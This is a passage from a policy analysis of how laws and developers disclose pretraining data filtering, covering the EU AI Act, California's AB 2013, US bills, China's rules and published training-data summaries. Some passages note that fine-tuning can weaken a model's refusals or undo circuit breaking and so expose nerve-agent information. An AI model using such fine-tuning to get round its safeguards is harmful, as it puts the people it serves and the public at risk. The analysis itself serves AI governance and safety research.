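| 1 | It filtered its web data | Nothing useful |
| 2 | A safety filter removed text about chemical weapons | Filtering is a plausible cause, because the subjects overlap |
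| 3 | The filter dropped pages with at least two listed terms and a classifier score of 60% or more | Harmless veterinary pages could have met both conditions, but it is unclear how many did |
| 4 | The filter kept 6% of 50,000 pages on animal poisoning and 92% of other veterinary pages | Only 3,000 pages on poisoning remain, so missing knowledge is the likely cause |
| 5 | The terms, classifier and code | By running its own manuals through the filter, the company can see which topics it rejects |
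| 6 | A sample of removed pages | Vets can read whether the filter removed treatment advice or something else |
| 7 | A searchable copy of all the pages, marked as kept or removed | Staff can check how many of the 400 answers were still in the training text |

The company's inference depends mostly on the retention rates. If the filter had kept 92% of the poisoning pages too, the company would suspect refusal training or later removal instead. Even full access to the pretraining data would not show whether the developer had also trained the model to refuse, so the company would need information about post-training or a further test.

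A simple test is to give the model a page from a veterinary manual with each question, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use supplied text. If the vets' model then answers correctly, it is more likely to have lacked the knowledge. If it still refuses, the developer has probably trained it to refuse, and may also have filtered the data. Confused answers would suggest a method such as circuit breaking.

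The company's next step depends on whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. If the knowledge is missing, the company can connect the model to a searchable library of manuals or pay for extensive training on specialist text. A few hundred example answers would probably teach the model to sound like a vet without teaching it the right doses. If the model is refusing, those examples might be enough, and a large training run would waste money.

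Whether dangerous information was filtered out before pretraining or suppressed afterwards also affects safety. A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary veterinary records might unintentionally weaken the model's refusals or undo circuit breaking, and so give its users access to information about nerve agents. The same fine-tuning would be much less likely to bring that information back if the developer had filtered it out before pretraining.

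## What present laws and bills require

The fourth premise of the argument for a mandate is that existing laws don't already require useful disclosure. Neither the EU AI Act nor California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish retention rates, which were the most useful fact for the vets' company. But the EU does require developers to document their filtering in confidence for regulators and, in less detail, for companies that build on their models. So the premise is stronger for public disclosure than for disclosure to officials.

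### The EU's public summary

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must tell the public what they trained each model on, in a "sufficiently detailed summary". A provider is, roughly, the organisation that puts the model on the EU market. The duty applies to open models as well as commercial ones, and the summary must cover every stage of training.

Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and takes account of trade secrets. The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must use.

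Besides copyright, the Commission's stated aims for the summary include helping companies that build on a model judge how diverse the data is, and helping researchers evaluate the model's limitations. Both aims would justify asking about filters. But the Commission weighed them against commercial secrecy and deliberately left most facts about filtering out of the template to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

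Section 3.2 of the template is the only compulsory field about removing text because of what it contains. Providers must describe in general terms how they avoided or removed content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The instructions list blacklists, keywords and classifiers as possible measures, but providers need not give specific details of their internal practices. Under the instructions, these measures "do not include data selection practices", such as selection to increase a model's capability.

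This wording excludes quality filters. It also excludes many safety filters, because it covers only illegal content, and swearing and most virology papers are legal. A provider would not have to use this field to describe a word list like C4's or a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to remove text related to biological weapons. If one classifier removed both terrorist material and offensive but legal jokes, the provider would have to mention only the terrorist material.

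Section 3.1 covers copyright opt-outs. EU law lets copyright holders reserve their rights against text and data mining. Providers must describe what they did to respect those reservations before and during data collection, including the opt-out protocols that they or their dataset suppliers followed. One example would be the Swiss National AI Institute's decision to apply a website's recent opt-out to crawls going back to 2013. Providers do not have to state how much text the opt-outs removed.

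### Selecting part of a public dataset

A field in Section 2.1 could still cover quality filters. The section concerns datasets that anyone can download for free, which the Commission says include snapshots of Common Crawl. Providers must identify each large dataset of this kind and, if they used only part of it, "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts".

Read literally, this duty covers quality filtering, because developers who start from Common Crawl use only a small part of it. The Olmo team's final training set, for example, included about one in eighty of the web documents the team started with. The exclusion in Section 3.2 doesn't cancel the duty, since it only defines which measures count as removing illegal content.

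A provider could read the field more narrowly, as covering only which snapshots or languages it downloaded. The Commission gives this reading some support by treating filtering as something a provider does after choosing a dataset. Under the template, a provider that filters a ready-made collection does not have to list the result as a separate dataset. Even on the broad reading, a provider has to disclose little about its "general approach." It might be enough to write "We selected high-quality English text," which would describe both DCLM's classifier and FineWeb-Edu's, even though the two rank pages very differently.

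The duty also depends on who collected the pages. Section 2.3 requires providers that crawl the web themselves to name their crawlers, describe the kinds of content and websites they crawled, and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The section has no field about selecting parts of the crawl, so if two companies ran identical quality filters, only the one that started from Common Crawl would have to indicate how it selected pages.

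The list of domains reveals little about filters. A domain belongs on the list only if the provider used some content from it for training. If a site is missing, the provider may never have crawled it, may have filtered out every page, or may have collected too little to put it in the top tenth. Even if a site is listed, the provider may have filtered out most of its pages.

Heavy filtering can let a provider leave a source unnamed. A provider must name a public dataset if it is large, meaning that after filtering it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, used for training. Suppose a provider trains on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, and one of those datasets was filtered from 2 trillion tokens down to 250 billion. That dataset is 2.5% of the total, so the provider can describe it in general terms along with other small datasets. If the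 filter had kept 400 billion tokens, the provider would have had to name it.

### Facts about the text that remains

Section 1.3 covers the whole training set after processing. Providers must describe its languages and types of content, and must also describe regional or demographic features if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

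Providers may report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range is so wide that FineWeb-Edu, with 1.3 trillion tokens, would share it with a dataset a hundredth of its size. Even exact figures would not show what share of the text was kept, because they count only the text left after filtering.

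Section 2.5 requires providers to give information about the AI models they used to generate synthetic training data, but the Commission excludes the use of AI models to clean or enrich data. Section 2.5 would therefore not require a developer that copied Hugging Face's method for FineWeb-Edu to name the language model whose ratings determined which pages it kept.

Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* recommended the blueprint by Warso and colleagues, which was broader than the Commission's template. The blueprint had separate sections on the diversity of the data and on how developers processed it. In the Commission's template, Section 3.3 is an optional field for other information about data processing.

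### What regulators can obtain

Article 53(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the provider's "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". Providers must also document how they obtained and selected the data, how they detected unsuitable sources and, where applicable, how they detected identifiable biases.

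The annex does not exempt data selection that increases a model's capability, so this duty covers quality filters. The required detail depends on the model's size and risk. The annex does not mention thresholds, word lists or retention rates.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the annex's requirements into a form. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. Five fields on the form relate to filtering.

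| Field | Recommended length | Regulators | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the provider obtained and selected data | 300 words | On request | No |
| How it processed the data, such as by cleaning | 300 words | On request | Yes |
| How it detected unsuitable sources, such as illegal content | 400 words | On request | No |
| How it addressed identifiable biases | 200 words | On request | No |
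| The data's subjects, regions and languages | 200 words | On request | No |

In three hundred words, a developer can explain the kinds and purposes of its filters, and perhaps its main criteria, but not the effect of each filter on many subjects, regions and dialects. The field on biases covers any steps a provider took to address them, so a provider that never measured retention by group could have nothing to report.

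Signatories have also agreed to supply any information beyond the form that the AI Office needs for its tasks, which could in principle include code or retention rates. Officials must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, may ask only for items from the form that are strictly necessary at the time, and must protect trade secrets in what they receive. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation, but doesn't require them to.

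### What companies that build on a model can obtain

Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII also require providers to tell companies that integrate a model into their own systems about its "curation methodologies". Unlike Annex XI, Annex XII doesn't list cleaning and filtering as examples. Under the Code, providers must give these companies the relevant part of the form without waiting for a request.

Companies building on the model receive the form's field on cleaning data, which gives the removal of irrelevant content such as advertisements as its example. Only regulators receive the field on selecting data. A provider that regards its quality classifier as a selection method could therefore leave it out of what its customers see, although Annex XI lists filtering as a type of curation.

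Signatories have also agreed to give customers, on request, further information they need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The vets' company could use this commitment to ask how many pages on animal poisoning the filter kept. The provider might refuse because the figure is a trade secret, since the commitment is subject to the protection of confidential business information.

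However, the vets' company had chosen an open-weight model, so it may have no such right. Article 53(2) exempts a provider from both kinds of documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply if the licence restricts people's freedom to use or modify the model, or if the model has systemic risk, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

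The exemption is poorly suited to filtering because published weights let a company test and adapt a model but don't show what the developer removed from the training data. Providers of exempt models must still release the public summary, but it covers quality filtering less than the other documents do.

### Safety filters on the most capable models

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, and a separate chapter of the Code sets out how signatories will meet them. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists eight examples of safety measures. The first is "filtering and cleaning training data", such as data that might teach a model to produce misleading accounts of its own reasoning.

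Signatories don't have to filter. They could instead train the model to refuse certain requests, or limit who can use it. But the measures they choose must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, and filtering resisted fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

A signatory that uses a filter as a safety measure must describe it in a report to the AI Office, explain why it is appropriate and state its limitations. The signatory must send this report without being asked, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Signatories may redact only what national security laws require. For their most capable models, they must usually update the report at least every six months.

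The AI Office would learn about a filter for biological weapons automatically, but would have to request information about a quality filter on the same model. Lucy and colleagues found that quality and language filters produced gaps between regions and occupations. Reports about safety measures would not normally reveal such gaps.

Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make a safety measure less effective. The summary must still describe the measures at a high level, which in practice means stating the kinds and purposes of safety filters.

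### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The EU duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave out information that they can't find, or that would take disproportionate effort to find, as long as they identify and justify the gap. When a provider trains a model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

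The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If it finds that a provider broke them intentionally or negligently, Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows it to fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, so a false account of a filter could itself lead to a fine.

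In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed parts of the Act but did not change Article 53. The European Commission's consolidated text marks amended passages, and Article 53 has no such marks.

Two other amendments affect filtering indirectly. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned some AI systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and others that could foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Recital 12 of the amending law lists "data cleaning" among the possible safeguards. This gives developers of image models a reason to filter their data and keep evidence of it, but it does not require them to tell the public.

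The second amendment concerns sensitive personal data, such as a person's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Omnibus extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and models where the processing is strictly necessary. A developer that wants to check whether its filter disproportionately removes text by or about a religious minority may need to identify that minority in its data. The amendment may remove a legal obstacle to this check, although developers still have no duty to perform it.

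### California's AB 2013

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The law covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. Developers must post the documentation before releasing a new system or a substantial modification of an existing one.

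The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets that covers 12 items, most of which concern the data's sources, size, dates and legal status. The ninth requires developers to state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose.

A developer could comply by writing something close to "Yes, we processed the data to improve quality and safety." This would satisfy the lowest level of disclosure and part of the second, since it gives a purpose but doesn't distinguish one filter from another. Developers don't have to disclose which subjects they filtered, what criteria they used or how much text they removed.

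An earlier, stronger version of the bill would have required developers to publish "a description of any cleaning, processing, or other modification", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June. The California Assembly's *AB 2013* analysis of another early version has almost the same wording. Before passing the bill, legislators replaced "a description of" with "whether there was". They also removed a requirement to give sample values from the datasets and narrowed the law from all AI systems to generative ones.

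The bill's author, Assembly member Jacqui Irwin, argued that consumers could use the documentation to compare competing systems and take precautions against their shortcomings. The change makes that harder. A description of each developer's filters might have allowed some comparison, but consumers can't compare systems using only a statement that filtering took place.

The words "by the developer" create another gap. If a company trains a model on FineWeb-Edu unchanged, it need not report the filtering under this item, because Hugging Face did it. The company would still have to identify the dataset's source or owner, so a reader could look up Hugging Face's published methods. A reader could not do this for a dataset from a vendor that keeps its methods secret.

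The law also applies to companies that substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning it. If a developer retrains a system with a new filter and its performance changes materially, the developer must post documentation again. The new description of data cleaning could be identical to the old one if the purpose of the filtering has not changed.

The list of required facts begins with the words "including, but not limited to". The trade group Chamber of Progress objected that the phrase made it unclear what developers would have to publish. In theory, it could require them to disclose more than the 12 listed items, but the law contains no standard for deciding how much more.

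AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, and military or national security systems available only to federal bodies. It has no express exemption for trade secrets, which became an issue when the AI company xAI challenged the law in court. The statute sets no penalty of its own and assigns enforcement to no agency. California re-enacted the relevant section in 2025 in a general tidying of its legal codes, and the text in AGORA, *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, leaves the item on data cleaning unchanged.

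### Proposals elsewhere in the United States

A federal bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would leave more of the decision about what developers must disclose to a regulator. Representative Don Beyer introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, a year to write rules on what developers must publish and what they must submit to the FTC. The rules would apply 90 days after the FTC issued them.

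The bill doesn't mention filtering. Developers would have to summarise the sources of their training data and how they collected it, and broadly describe its size and composition, including demographic and language information. They would also have to describe their "data governance procedures". The FTC could interpret that phrase to include filters and require a detailed account of them, or it could accept a paragraph about how staff approve new datasets.

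The composition requirement would be useful for studying social bias, but the bill defines training data as the data on which a model "was trained", which excludes the pages that a filter removed. A developer could report that 0.03% of its documents were in African American English without revealing whether the share was higher before filtering.

The bill would apply to a developer that meets any one of four conditions:

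- Its model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a significant risk to security, consumers, civil rights or public health.
- The model has more than 10 million monthly users.
- People download the model more than 10 million times a month.
- The developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.

The bill would exempt fully open-source models but does not define the term. If the term covers only models whose developers have published their data and filtering code, outsiders would lose little information because of the exemption. If it covers any model with downloadable weights, the exemption would have the same weakness as the EU's.

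Developers could redact information to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another federal law. Trade secrecy is not a listed ground. Developers would have to identify each redaction and briefly justify it. The FTC would treat violations like breaches of its existing rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, with the same penalties.

New York's Assembly Bill A6578, introduced in 2025, is closer to California's law. It would also require developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. These summaries would not be much more informative than those California requires.

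The federal government can also set conditions on the AI models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors may show they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. The order also told officials to avoid, where practicable, requiring sensitive technical data. A vendor could describe its data filters to show this openness, but it may provide other evidence instead.

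### China's filtering rules

China regulates filtering and requires developers to report on it to the state. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use data from lawful sources and take effective steps to improve its quality, including accuracy and diversity. If regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithms work.

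Under a technical standard that China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, a provider should assess each source before collecting text from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The provider should then filter out the remaining illegal or harmful content using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human checks.

The standard also sets tests for the filtered data. Staff should read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% must pass. Automated checks should cover at least 10% of the data, with a pass rate of at least 98%. The listed risks include discrimination, violations of other people's rights, and content that violates "core socialist values", so providers must also filter for political reasons.

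Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a provider must register it with the authorities. Under the 2024 standard, providers assess themselves against each requirement and submit the results with supporting evidence. Officials can therefore learn how a provider filters its data and how well samples of the remaining text do in tests. They don't necessarily learn what share of each kind of text the filter removed, because the tests check for prohibited text that the filter missed, not acceptable text that it removed.

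Under the Chinese system, a provider can improve its pass rate by filtering more strictly, even if this also removes harmless writing about a sensitive subject. A requirement to report retention rates would reveal such losses. The Chinese system shows that a government can require developers to document and test their filters, but the public sees little of this information, including what it would show about political censorship.

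### How the laws compare

Public disclosure rules in the EU and California mainly cover the data that developers used for training. Developers can therefore describe the text left after filtering in some detail without revealing how the filter changed it. The table assigns each law a disclosure level. Level 1 is a bare statement that filtering took place, level 2 covers the kinds and purposes of filters, and level 3 covers their criteria and thresholds. Where a law is vague, the table gives the level that a developer would probably have to meet.

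| Law or proposal | Facts about filtering | Audience | Level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Measures against illegal content, copyright opt-outs, and the general approach to selecting parts of large public datasets | Public | 2, with most quality filters left out | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU technical documentation (Annex XI) | Filtering, selection of data, and measures against unsuitable sources and bias | Regulators, on request | 2 or 3, and possibly higher if regulators ask | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
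| EU information for companies building on a model (Annex XII) | Curation methods | Those companies | 2, and possibly higher on request | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Filters used as safety measures, and their limitations | AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | 2 or 3 for the AI Office, 2 for the public | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
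| California's AB 2013 | Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why | Public | 1 and part of 2 | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Composition of the training data and "data governance procedures" | Public and the FTC | For the FTC to decide | Bill introduced in March 2026 |
| New York's A6578 | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | Public | 1 and part of 2 | Bill introduced in 2025 |
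| China's 2023 measures and 2024 standard | Filtering methods and pass rates for samples of the remaining text | The state | 3, plus test results | Measures in force since August 2023 |

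## What published summaries and data cards reveal

The fourth premise also depends on what developers have chosen to publish beyond what the law requires. Most large AI companies have said little more than that they filtered their data for quality and safety. Some open projects and one large company, IBM, have published their criteria, thresholds and code.

### From five summaries to eighty

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, made an early check of the summaries that the EU AI Act requires. In January 2026 they used search engines and AI search tools, and looked by hand through model pages, legal pages and technical reports. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers. They also found a file in Microsoft's Phi-4 repository laid out much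 like the Commission's template.

They scored these five documents on 242 metrics. For each metric, they judged whether one piece of information was sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and they gave important metrics more weight. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether people can easily obtain and understand it.

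| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency of the data-processing section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | 100% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | 98.7% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | 100% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | 92.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | 52.0% |

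Microsoft's file left out whole sections. Microsoft answered the template's question about public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant the file to be a public summary, so the F may be a grade for a document with another purpose. One researcher scored each document and another then verified the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between independent scorers would be.

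Large developers began publishing training data summaries in large numbers shortly before the European Commission gained its power to fine them on 2 August 2026. OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin keeps a running assessment of the summaries. On 7 August, it reported that it had assessed 39 and that 20 were still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and another 46 models that seemed to need one but for which the lab had found none.

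The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. For transparency, 15 got a B or better, 46 got a C or C+, and three got some form of D. Most of the 15 came from smaller companies and public or open projects, although Nvidia also had one. All six graded summaries from OpenAI got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's eight got C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Google's two got C+ for transparency and C for usefulness.

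The AI Accountability Lab's preliminary list of missing summaries includes 14 models from Google, six from Anthropic, and four each from OpenAI and IBM. Summaries for related models may cover some of these. Google, for example, published one document for a whole family of Gemini models. The lab objects that models in such a family can differ significantly in their training, so a reader can't tell which data went into which model.

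### What the grades measure

These grades are a poor measure of openness about filters. Only 17 of the 242 metrics concern data processing, and those cover copyright opt-outs as well as illegal content. Thirty concern the document itself, including how easily people can find and read it. Hugging Face lost points because its web page was hard to save, and SpeakLeash lost points for referring readers to outside papers instead of describing its public data sources in the summary.

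The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores each section of the summary for a model that Anthropic released in July 2026. The data-processing section scored 90% for transparency, the highest of the eight sections, while the section on public datasets scored 36%. Yet Anthropic's whole account of filtering in the data-processing section is one sentence about illegal content. The lab judges summaries against the Commission's template, which requires very little information about quality filters, so a developer can score well without mentioning them.

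A summary can also lose marks for transparency while describing filtering in detail. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four developers that had published labelled summaries, but by the time they wrote, only the Apertus team had replied. The team accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. That summary, for Apertus 1.5, got a B+ for transparency, down from an A, although it describes filtering in far more detail than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The team had ticked "yes" for the use of web crawlers but left out the fields that should follow, and omissions like this lower the score.

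The grades show that most large developers give vague answers even to a modest form. Finding out what they have disclosed about filtering requires reading the answers themselves.

### Four accounts of filtering

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model's text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It also mentions removing duplicates and using "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information. OpenAI says its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The word "may" means the sentence would be true even if OpenAI had used only one of these methods.

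The most specific disclosures concern copyright. When website owners opt out of OpenAI's crawler, OpenAI also applies those opt-outs to public web datasets, where they are available. It also uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets as a "signal" when deciding which sites to exclude. Readers could look up the list, but they wouldn't know which of the listed sites OpenAI excluded.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, contains less. Anthropic writes that it removes illegal content through measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". The summary does not mention quality filters, removal of duplicates or filters for legal but harmful text, and Anthropic marked the optional field on other data processing "Not applicable". Anthropic researchers had tested a filter for information about weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety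 through Pretraining Data Filtering*, but the summary does not make clear whether Anthropic used such a filter for Opus 5.

Both companies name Common Crawl as a source, but they don't describe their general approach to selecting pages from it, which the template asks for. OpenAI's entry is a single sentence stating that the training data includes text from Common Crawl. Neither company identifies the snapshots it used. To estimate what a filter removed, an outsider would first need to know which pages the developer started with.

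Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists deduplication, compliance with website opt-outs, and filtering for safety and quality. Google names some targets, including pornographic and violent content and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse. Google also says it filters "on a case-by-case basis", so readers can't assume that every source went through every filter.

The Swiss National AI Institute discloses much more about Apertus 1.5. It names its main text datasets, several of which have published filtering methods, and lists the further filters it applied to them. It removed toxic text with a classifier built on a multilingual language model and trained on a public collection of labelled examples. It says it also passed most datasets through quality classifiers, which it makes available. The code that prepared the text for the first Apertus models is public. When the institute wrote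 the summary in July, it had yet to release the equivalent code for version 1.5, but it described the filtering as very similar.

The table gives the disclosure level of each of the four accounts. Level 2 covers the kinds and purposes of filters, and level 5 covers the classifiers and code themselves.

| Model | What the developer disclosed | Level | What a bias auditor could predict |
|---|---|---|---|
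| Claude Opus 5 | General measures against illegal content | 2 for illegal content, nothing on other filters | Nothing about how filters affected any group |
| GPT-6 Astra | Quality, safety and personal-data filters, and possible methods against illegal content | 2 | Nothing specific to this model |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Quality and safety filters, with some of the subjects they target | 2 | Which subjects to test, such as sexual health, but not what the filters removed |
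| Apertus 1.5 | Named datasets, the toxicity classifier's training data, quality classifiers and the earlier code | 5, apart from the newest code | Which groups' text the filters remove more often, after running the classifiers |

OpenAI's summary doesn't help an auditor judge whether its safety filters removed a larger share of African American English than of White-aligned English. An auditor who knows the research on C4 and Perspective API might guess that they did, but would guess the same about any developer that filters for safety. For some groups, even the direction of the difference is unclear. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that harm filters removed more text about women, while quality filters removed more about men. OpenAI used both kinds, and its summary has no figures showing which effect was larger.

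An auditor could measure the effect in Apertus by running the toxicity classifier on harmless pages in two dialects. If it would remove 80 of 1,000 pages in one dialect and 20 of 1,000 in the other, the retention rates would be 92% and 98%. The filter would therefore multiply the ratio of harmless pages in the first dialect to those in the second by 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94. The auditor would then have to repeat the test for the quality classifiers and for the filters that other organisations had applied to the source datasets. This would take a lot of work, but the institute has published most of what an auditor would need.

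The Apertus summary is the most detailed, but it doesn't give retention rates for dialects, regions or subjects. A reader who doesn't know how to run a classifier learns little more about bias from it than from Google's model card.

OpenAI's and Google's statements would satisfy the data-cleaning item in California's AB 2013, so the companies could repeat them in an AB 2013 statement without telling outsiders anything new.

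### An index of thirteen companies

The EU summaries follow a form that mostly avoids filtering. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, whose latest edition dates from December 2025, asks about it directly. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, including three about data processing:

- which methods the company uses to turn the data it acquires into training data
- the main purpose of each method
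- how the company carries out each method

The standard is not very demanding. A company can give the purpose as "removes toxic data" and the technique as a simple classifier trained on Wikipedia. It could get all three points without giving a threshold or a retention rate.

OpenAI got none of the three. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which runs the Index, sets out the company's answers for its o3 model. OpenAI wrote that it used "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", filtered out personal information, and used its moderation system and safety classifiers against harmful content. The scorers found "no substantive information" about the processing as a whole.

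OpenAI's 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra is only slightly more informative. The company newly mentions duplicate removal, keyword rules, hash-matching and the piracy list. But it is vaguer about classifiers. OpenAI said it used safety classifiers for o3, whereas for GPT-6 Astra it wrote that its measures against illegal content "may include" classifiers. The EU duty has led OpenAI to publish more documents, but the public still can't tell how its filters select text.

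Mistral and Midjourney also got no points for data processing, since they failed all 34 criteria about the resources used to build a model, while IBM met them all. The average score on the five criteria about the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages, was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate its model, so outsiders can't judge how well the companies filtered out test questions.

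The Index is weaker evidence that companies have become more secretive. The average score fell sharply in 2025, but the researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 criteria and changed another 36, deliberately making some stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14. Among companies scored in both years, the drop ranged from two points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. Some companies did withdraw information they had previously published, but the researchers' example is AI21 Labs' figures for computing power and energy, not filtering.

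Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into taking part. The researchers compiled reports for the six companies that sent none. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the process scored considerably higher, and the average rose by almost ten points after companies responded to their first scores. A low score may partly reflect a company's unwillingness to fill in a long questionnaire. This applies less to OpenAI's zero on data processing, because OpenAI submitted its own report.

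### A fuller account from a large company

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows how much a commercial developer can disclose about a model it sells to businesses. IBM describes an eight-step pipeline for its Granite models and gives the purpose of each step and the tool used. The steps include a blocklist of addresses known for pirated or harmful content, a language filter that keeps 12 languages, and classifiers for hateful, abusive and profane text.

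IBM also says it removes a document if more than 90% of its lines are bullet points, if more than 30% of its lines end in an ellipsis, or if it has more than one symbol for every ten words. These rules come from DeepMind's MassiveText, and Reflection found MassiveText's standard rules unsuitable for mathematics, code and science pages. Readers who know this have reason to ask whether IBM exempted technical text, while the statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give them no basis for such a specific question.

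Readers can also make some predictions about languages. IBM estimates that 80% of its non-code documents are in English, 2.3% in French and 0.19% in Arabic. Its filter keeps 12 languages, and Polish isn't one of them. A Polish company could therefore expect Granite to have learned little Polish in pretraining, and would know that IBM's filter was one cause. The Arabic figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how much Arabic text IBM had before filtering.

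Outsiders can fill some of that gap. According to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the company gave the Linux Foundation its data-preparation software and the recipe for GneissWeb, a filtered dataset of ten trillion tokens that supplies much of Granite's language ability. Common Crawl later published the annotations for the dataset. Researchers should be able to use these and the public crawl to calculate what share of different kinds of pages the recipe keeps. IBM did not report these rates itself, so its own disclosure meets levels 3 and 5 but not level 4.

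IBM published all this even though data processing was expensive. It told the Index that it spent about $4 million on processing data for one Granite model, out of a total of about $10 million. Yet the AI Accountability Lab found no EU public summary for any of the four IBM models it thought needed one. If its search was thorough, IBM is failing a legal duty that Anthropic and OpenAI have met for most of their recent models. IBM is still one of the most open companies about filtering, and outsiders can learn more about filters from it than from Anthropic or OpenAI.

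A few open projects have gone further. The Olmo 3 report counts the documents removed at each step, and Reflection published how much text on each subject survived Beam's filters, which is a level 4 disclosure. These projects show that developers can measure and publish such figures. Someone choosing between Claude, Gemini and GPT can use the figures only to guess what those models' filters might do.

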